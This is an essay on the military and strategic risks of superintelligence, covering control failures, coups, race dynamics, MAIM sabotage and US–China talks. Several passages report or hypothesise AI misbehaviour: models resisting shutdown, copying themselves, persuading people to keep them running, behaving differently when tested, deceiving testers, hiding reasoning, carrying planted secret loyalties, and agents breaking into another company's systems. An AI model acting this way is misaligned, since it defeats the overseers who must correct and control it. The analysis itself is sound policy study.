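Extrapolating from this to a superintelligence is difficult. Better training might make oversteps much rarer, but a government would run far more copies, each able to do more damage. If it runs a million copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a serious overstep, it should expect an average of one a day. To have a 90% chance of getting through a year without any, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in 3.5 billion per copy per day. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the risk was that low, it would have to run a million copies for about 28 years without a serious overstep.

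As with the submarines, the failures may not be independent. Copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so thousands could fail at once. Testing is also limited because leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues note. A perfect test record might therefore show only that a system behaves well in tests.

### Whether it would be an instrument or an agent

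Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks the comparison with weapons fails on the question of control. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he writes that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent". He expects a superintelligence to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. Building one would then mean giving the most powerful weapon ever made control over itself.

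Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes much the same argument in Persuasion. He calls superintelligence "the ultimate principal-agent problem". Economists use that term when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and may want something else, as when an owner can't judge a builder's work. Miotti thinks the problem would be far worse with a system whose makers don't understand how it works. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

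Rendall and colleagues explain why training might not produce obedience. Developers reward a model for doing what they want, but many goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training. Developers could find out which goal the model has only when circumstances change. Whatever that goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources, so it would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no malice towards people. It might copy itself to other computers, persuade someone to leave it on, or offer its services to a foreign government.

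Each step is plausible, but some have more evidence than others. Researchers have seen current systems break rules in pursuit of a reward and deceive the people testing them. But it is an assumption that a superintelligence would want to stay on and could make sure that it did. Copying itself may also be difficult, because a model of that size would need a lot of specialised hardware, whose owners might notice. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, most thought power-seeking AI by 2043 was less likely than not, though 40% thought there was at least an even chance.

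A government might also find it hard to switch off a system that was still following orders. If it used the system to run its air defences, intelligence and supply lines, turning it off in a crisis would partly disarm the country. Officials who suspected something was wrong would have a strong reason to wait for proof before shutting it down.

The distinction between instruments and agents is less sharp than Browne suggests, since governments already rely on agents. Generals and spies have their own aims, and states have controlled most of them through pay, law, rival services and the threat of prison. But a general is roughly as clever as the minister he answers to, can't copy himself and eventually retires. These methods of control work because the minister can usually find another general to check on the first.

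### Two replies

Control may improve as AI does. A better model is less likely to misunderstand an order, and developers could use AI systems to monitor each other or to research how to control AI. This would probably prevent many accidental errors, but it would help less if a system understood an order and broke a rule anyway. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse in the British tests, which at least shows that control doesn't improve automatically. Using AI to check AI also works only if the checkers don't have the same fault as the systems they check.

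According to NDTV, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said the company does not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system more capable than humans would obey. He called the risk from current models "low". Both statements could easily be true, because people can still check much of what current models do.

A reply to Miotti, also published in Persuasion, dismisses the idea that AI systems will develop their own goals as a science-fiction trope. It also argues that chatbots are easier to understand than older software because anyone can read their reasoning in plain language. That is useful when the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't always. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

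A government could lose control of an AI system even if the system never invented a goal and pursued it against humanity. The sceptic is right that nobody has seen that happen, but the Hugging Face agents entered another company's computers in pursuit of the goal they already had.

### Why an unreliable weapon may be worse for everyone else

Nuclear planners want a weapon to always work when the leader orders it and never work otherwise, which they call the "always/never" problem. A system that might disobey meets neither requirement, because it could refuse an order or act without one.

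Doubt about whether the system will always obey makes it less useful to its owner. The leader in the earlier calculation needed a chance of success above 99%. If the plan would work 99% of the time with an obedient system, and there is a 5% chance that the system won't obey, the chance of success falls to about 94%. A careful leader wouldn't attack at those odds, so the risk of disobedience may provide some protection against the deliberate uses that worry the owner's rivals.

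Doubt about "never" has the opposite effect. A missile that fails to launch when ordered usually stays in its silo, but an AI system that disobeys an order may do something else. Deterrence might not restrain it, because it would have no cities or population to threaten. Its owner might still keep it running, because the owner would get all the military and economic benefit while the whole world shared the risk. A 5% chance of disobedience might be far too high for a nuclear strike but seem acceptable to officials who only wanted help designing drones.

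Doubt about whether a superintelligence would obey a government strengthens the case that it is dangerous but weakens the case that it would give the government a decisive military advantage. Advocates who say that nobody could control the system can't also assume that a government would win a war by using it.

### Who in the government gives the orders

Perfect obedience would raise another problem. When officials disagree, a system can't obey "the government" as a whole, so it has to take orders from particular people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

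Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help, and those people can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and commanders later testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials and obeyed only the president, nobody would be left to refuse. Aschenbrenner's robotic army, which would never join a coup against the government, also couldn't refuse to join one led by the head of government.

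Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. Someone who helps to train a system might make it serve them while it appears to serve the state. If the system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The idea that a loyalty could be subtle enough to survive years of inspection extrapolates from this result.

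The third danger they describe is exclusive access. A few people at the top of a company or a secret government project might have access to a much better system than anyone else, including the courts, the legislature and the rest of the army. Nationalising a project could make this worse by moving it out of public view. The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president, and Representative Lori Trahan has complained that it lacks a strategy backed by Congress.

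Officials could also keep their formal authority but lose most of their real power. If nobody involved can check a superintelligence's advice, approving it becomes a habit. In *AI #196*, Zvi describes a late-November argument over whether building such systems inevitably means handing power to them. Some critics accuse Anthropic of planning to hand over power, but Zvi thinks the company has no plan at all.

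Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the same capabilities. These measures are sensible but have drawbacks. Wider access gives spies more people to recruit. A system that refuses illegal orders is also, by design, not fully under its government's control. Somebody would have to decide in advance which orders it should refuse, and at present that would mostly be the company that trains it.

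## Whether a government would use it and how rivals would respond

A government whose superintelligence obeyed every order would still have to decide to use it. States have been far more willing to launch cyberattacks than nuclear attacks. A superintelligence might help with either, so the chance that a leader would use it depends a lot on which kind of attack they are considering.

### What would make use more or less likely

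A leader could start much smaller with a superintelligence than with a nuclear missile, which he can't call back or plausibly deny launching. He could order the superintelligence to read a rival's diplomatic messages, then to spoil one batch in twenty at a missile factory, then to blind a radar station for ten minutes, and he could stop after any of these steps. None of them would have to kill anyone. The rival might blame the spoiled batches on bad workmanship, and even if it suspected an attack, it would have trouble justifying a war over a brief radar failure.

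But the total risk of discovery grows with each attack. If the victim has a 5% chance of tracing each attack, and the chances are independent, it has about a 64% chance of tracing at least one of twenty. A leader who considers each attack separately might keep approving them until one is traced and starts a crisis he never chose.

A lead that may soon vanish also makes use more likely. In the earlier calculation for a disarming strike, a leader needed a chance of success above 99% if failure would be 100 times as bad as success would be good. That assumed waiting cost him nothing. Let *C* be how much worse off he expects the country to be if he waits, because the rival catches up or attacks first. With *G* for the gain from success and *L* for the loss from failure, as before, the condition becomes:

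*p > (L − C)/(L + G)*

If *G* is 1, *L* is 100 and *C* is 50, the strike needs only about a 50% chance of success. A leader would have to believe that waiting was half as bad as a failed nuclear attack. That is hard to believe, but a frightened government might believe it.

The main reason for a government to hold back is the threat of retaliation, and another is doubt about whether the system's advice is right. Secret capabilities also tend to lose their value once the enemy has seen them, so a government might not want to use its best one in a minor dispute. Allies who saw a government switch off another country's radars would also wonder about their own, and some might start building nuclear weapons.

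Small, deniable attacks seem very likely, because states already carry them out with weaker tools. A government seems unlikely to launch an all-out strike on a nuclear power unless its own leader is very frightened.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The best historical test is the period when only one country had the bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month, in a war it was already fighting against an enemy that couldn't retaliate with one. It remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, and it didn't use the bomb again in those four years, although its relations with Moscow became much worse.

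Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues say the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, though much of what he said was about threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. President Harry Truman was more reluctant. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he told advisers that the atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon", according to the diary of David Lilienthal, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman supplied Berlin by air. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

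The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than one might expect. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and rejected the American plan for international control.

American restraint while only the United States had the bomb is fairly encouraging, but the analogy with superintelligence fails in several places. The bomb didn't give the United States a decisive military advantage, so its restraint was partly due to a lack of means. The country had nine bombs at the end of June 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

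American officials also thought they had more time. In 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, so they felt less pressure to act than if they had known how close it was. To stop the Soviet programme, Truman would probably have had to start a war, whereas a government with a superintelligence might hope to cripple a rival's project quietly and keep its monopoly.

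The years after 1949 provide some evidence that a lack of means was not the only reason for American restraint. By 1953, the United States had more than a thousand warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, yet the United States accepted a draw in Korea without using any. But another government with the same lead might have behaved differently.

### How the pursuit alone could cause a war

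Trying to build a superintelligence could cause a war even if nobody succeeded. Katzke and Futerman start from the premise that the winner of the race to build one would gain a decisive military advantage. Rivals that believed this would have to treat the leader's project as a threat to their survival and attack before it succeeded. They might use hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think these non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

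They see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the state would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide the project. But the project's demand for electricity, chips and scientists would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

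If rivals can steal the leading government's work on superintelligence, it loses its lead, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

The argument is strong against people who want the United States to race, because anyone who says superintelligence would let its owner defeat every other state has to expect those states to respond.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and RAND political scientist Karl Mueller trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The expectation can be dangerous even if it is wrong. A government that mistakenly believed its rival was six months from dominance would have the same reason to attack as if it were right.

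Governments could easily misjudge who would win a conflict. They can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both conclude that they would win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that a rival's hackers had already crippled its forces.

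However, Rendall and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would be much higher if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war.

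History mostly supports the doubts. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but didn't do it.

### Whether restraint can be rational

Leaders who understand these dangers may still race because they expect the other side to. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would either escape control or leave the United States at China's mercy. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the system because building carries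 the lower risk.

Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement could change this, since both sides would prefer that nobody built one. They give the outcomes scores, shown here for one of the two countries:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

(In their own table, read in the usual way, the 2 and the 0 are the other way round, but the argument needs them as they are here.)

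Each country does best by doing what the other does, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. This leaves more hope than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. With these scores, a country does better on average by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

But that result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think that even a country with no competitor would risk a war, a loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Someone who gave it a 9 would need to be more than 50% confident that the other side would hold back before holding back too. Someone who gave it more than 10 would always race. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how good winning would be.

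### Whether fear of disaster slows an AI race

Fear of catastrophe has helped to restrain nuclear powers, and it might seem likely to restrain AI developers. Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. He compares the race with a nuclear first strike, which is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

*V\* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π*

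*V\** is the threshold value of the prize, *I* is the cost of mounting the attack, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if the attack fails, and *π* is the chance that the attack disarms the enemy. The attacker wins the prize with probability *π*, suffers *D* with probability 1 − *π*, and pays *I* either way. If it doesn't attack, it gains and loses nothing.

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and *π* is 90%, the prize has to be worth more than about 12 to justify starting a war. If *D* is 1,000, it has to be worth more than about 112. The worse the war would be, the greater the prize has to be, and this is what deters a nuclear first strike.

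Tan gives the same letters different meanings for the AI race. *V* is the value of the AI, *I* is the cost of building and deploying it, *D* is the harm if it turns out not to share its developer's goals, and *π* is the chance that it does. He adds *S*, the loser's share of the prize, which he takes to be about zero because he expects the winner to dominate completely.

The crucial difference is that a dangerous AI would harm both countries, whichever of them deployed it. *D* therefore counts equally against going first and against letting the rival go first. When Tan compares the two choices, it cancels out:

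*V\* = I/((1 − 2S)π)*

With the same numbers and *S* at zero, the threshold for rushing to deploy is about 1.1, whether *D* is 100 or 1,000. But the winner comes out ahead only if the AI is worth more than 12 when *D* is 100, or more than 112 when *D* is 1,000. If the AI's worth falls between the two thresholds, both sides rush to deploy a system that they expect to make them worse off, because they expect to be even worse off if the other deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

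Fear of unsafe AI can even speed up the race. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. If an unsafe AI would cause a loss *D* of 100, going first instead of letting the rival do so reduces the government's expected loss from 20 to 10. That reduction is ten times the project's cost.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption of total dominance is doubtful. A loser with nuclear weapons could probably keep its independence, as North Korea has against far richer enemies, and it could copy or steal some of the winner's technology. If the loser kept 40% of the prize, the threshold would rise from 1.1 to about 5.6. If the two sides shared it equally, neither would gain by going first. But only a large share makes much difference. In the example with *D* at 100, the loser would need to keep about 48% before the two countries were as cautious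 as would be best for them together.

The result also depends on a less obvious assumption, that if one side waits, the other will certainly deploy. Let *q* be the chance that it does. If *S* is zero, the threshold becomes:

*V\* = (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π*

This is Tan's result if *q* is 1 and the nuclear formula if *q* is 0. If *q* is 0.5, the threshold is about 7 when *D* is 100 and about 57 when *D* is 1,000, so the size of the disaster matters again. It has no restraining effect only when each side is sure that the other won't wait.

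Tan describes a RAND paper by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which two countries choose whether to start racing. Cooperation can be stable in that model if the harm from a misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan's model starts with a race already under way, which may explain why its results are less hopeful. Much of an agreement's value would therefore come from persuading each side that the other might really wait.

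Tan shows that the restraint on deployment also returns if only the first country to deploy is penalized. He suggests requiring developers to post a deposit that they would lose if they deployed an AI without a safety certificate. A regulator could not easily make a superpower pay, but a rival could punish it by attacking its AI project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to openly threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the stand-off in which each nuclear power can destroy the other. They think the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another and that governments should make the stand-off more stable.

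The first step is for spies to detect any rival project that aims for a monopoly on superintelligence, particularly by having AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough to let spies monitor most companies' projects.

Each side would then threaten to disable the other's projects, specifying which ones and how far it was prepared to go. A rival that knew this in advance would be less likely to mistake an attack on one data centre for the start of a general war.

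If the rival carried on, the attacker would start with the least violent sabotage. An insider could corrupt the training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the rival might not notice. If that didn't work, the attacker could openly disable the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

A state could bury its data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They also want governments to put large data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that an attacker could spare people and ordinary AI services. If this worked, no state would try for a monopoly, and the stand-off would give everyone a reason to negotiate.

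#### Objections and replies

The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that this criticism confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. That reply is fair if the rival really is seeking dominance, but it doesn't help a state wrongly suspected of doing so.

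A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence would be hard to distinguish from ordinary AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, and it isn't clear whether China should attack at that level, at 60% or never. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was following the rules, though they admit that this is speculative.

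Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a programme, and the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney share that doubt in their critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A company that keeps copies of its model and code can start again after an attack. The country with the best AI would probably also have the best cyber defences, so sabotage could become harder as its lead grew and its rivals became more eager to stop it. If cyberattacks failed, those rivals would be left with missiles, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

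AI Frontiers accepts that most people don't yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expects norms to adapt to strategic realities. They might, but until they do, a government that bombed a data centre would look like the aggressor to most of the world, and the country it attacked would be more likely to retaliate.

MAIM is plausible as a prediction, since a frightened state probably would try sabotage. But it would keep the peace much less well than nuclear deterrence does, because a state relying on it has to attack first, on the basis of an intelligence estimate, while a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked.

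### Surviving the race instead of winning it

In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her essay in a RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps proposes accelerating AGI development, arguing that this could make relations between the powers more stable. The argument has some merit, because countries are more likely to miscalculate when nobody knows who is ahead, and a shorter period of doubt would leave less time for mistakes. AI might also help governments understand each other or check that everyone is keeping an agreement. But faster development leaves less time for making systems safe. Ending the doubt might also reveal that one side is about to lose, which is when a preventive attack would be most tempting.

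Frelinger and Mueller published a strategy called "AGI Rideout" in April 2026. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. The idea draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer by building forces that could survive a first strike. Similarly, a country that expects to survive a few years of being behind in AI has less reason to attack the leader.

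Strengthening defences seems a good approach for a government that doesn't know whether or when AGI will arrive, because backup power stations and better-protected networks would be useful anyway. It also doesn't require a rival's consent. It would fail if the leader's advantage grew too fast for any defence to keep up, which is the case that most worries people who think a decisive advantage is possible.

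Rideout also conflicts with MAIM in an important way, because a more resilient AI industry would be harder to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, since the threat of sabotage depends on being able to damage them. A government would have to decide whether it was more worried about an attack on its own project or about being unable to stop someone else's.

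*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances between the two sides as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, wrote the essay for a project on threats to stability in the race to AGI.

### Cooperation and a treaty ban

Rendall and colleagues think the United States might start the AI race it fears. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But China could still feel compelled to race if American officials keep saying one has begun.

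One recommendation is to start with safety research, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could similarly publish a method for keeping AI under control, and other governments would have good reason to adopt it.

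The comparison is imperfect because a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful, while a method that made AI reliably obedient would also make it a more useful weapon. Sharing the method would reduce the danger of an uncontrolled system, but it would also remove one of the doubts that might stop a government from using one it controls. Sharing is probably still worthwhile, since an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone.

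Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty banning superintelligence would work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the ban, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. That suspicion would have some basis, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They say inspections have worked best for weapons that the economy doesn't depend on and that are easy to distinguish from civilian technology, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That seems doubtful in late 2026, because companies use much the same models to serve customers and to do AI research. An inspector might see the same chips running similar software in both cases.

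Very large training runs are easier to find because they need huge data centres. Limiting them could buy time, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Enforcing a ban might also require sabotage against a state that broke it. A treaty could therefore end up relying on threats similar to those of MAIM, though an attack with international backing would be less likely to look like the start of a war.

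### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have agreed to talk, but about much less than a ban. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also mentions talks in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The ministry said it respected Washington's wording but did not clearly adopt the term "super intelligence" itself.

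The Greek site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. He said the countries were still setting up the channel, and he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of the technology. He announced no limits on what either country could build.

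The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could help. But Washington would first have to know what had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI took a week to link it to its own agents, which would be a very long time in a military crisis.

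Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. VOA also reports that President Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China.
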